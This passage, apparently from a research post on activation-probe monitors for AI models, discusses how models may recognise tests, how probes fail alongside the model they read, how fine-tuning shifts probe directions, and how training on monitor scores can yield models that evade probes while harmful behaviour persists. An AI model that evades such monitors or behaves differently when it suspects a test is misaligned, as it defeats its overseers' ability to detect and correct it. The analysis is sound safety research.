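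These probes are still useful for comparing a safety test with live traffic. If the probes' scores on the two hardly overlap, the test differs from deployment in some way that the model represents, and the test's designers can look for the cause. Some differences may be unavoidable. As the UK AISI case study points out, people probably don't yet use these models for many high-stakes tasks, so a model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test.

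### The independence problem

An activation monitor uses the activations of the model it checks, so the two can fail together. McKenzie and colleagues found that humour sometimes lowered their probe's score on high-stakes messages, and they suggest that the monitored model may have misread the intent. If a model mistakes a serious threat for a joke, its reply will be wrong and the probe will give the message a low score. A monitor that uses a different model to read the text might make different mistakes.

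The lower correlation between Anthropic's probe and its separate classifier is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the probe is independent of the model it reads. Anthropic also argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. That argument is about attacks by users, and it is less reassuring about a model whose own training has shaped those representations.

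Training can unintentionally change what a probe measures. Heidari and colleagues followed two models through training and found that the first round of fine-tuning rotated the "test" direction by about 44 degrees in one model and 34 in the other. Later rounds hardly moved it. Refitting a probe requires labelled examples, and for deliberate misbehaviour those would again be substitutes for real cases.

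The risk is greater if developers use a monitor's score to train the model or to choose between versions of it. Both practices favour models that score well, whether they behave better or just represent their behaviour in a way the probe doesn't detect. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmful behaviour persisted while activations evaded such probes. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping at least one monitor out of training and model selection, and by checking it against behaviour that people have verified in other ways.

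The monitors could also use activations from a separate, trusted model that reads the same conversation. The untrusted model could then influence the monitor only through its text. The small losses in Oldfield and colleagues' paraphrase experiment are encouraging, but those monitors still read the activations of the model that had produced the answer. A separate model's activations would not contain any plan that the untrusted model had computed but never written down.
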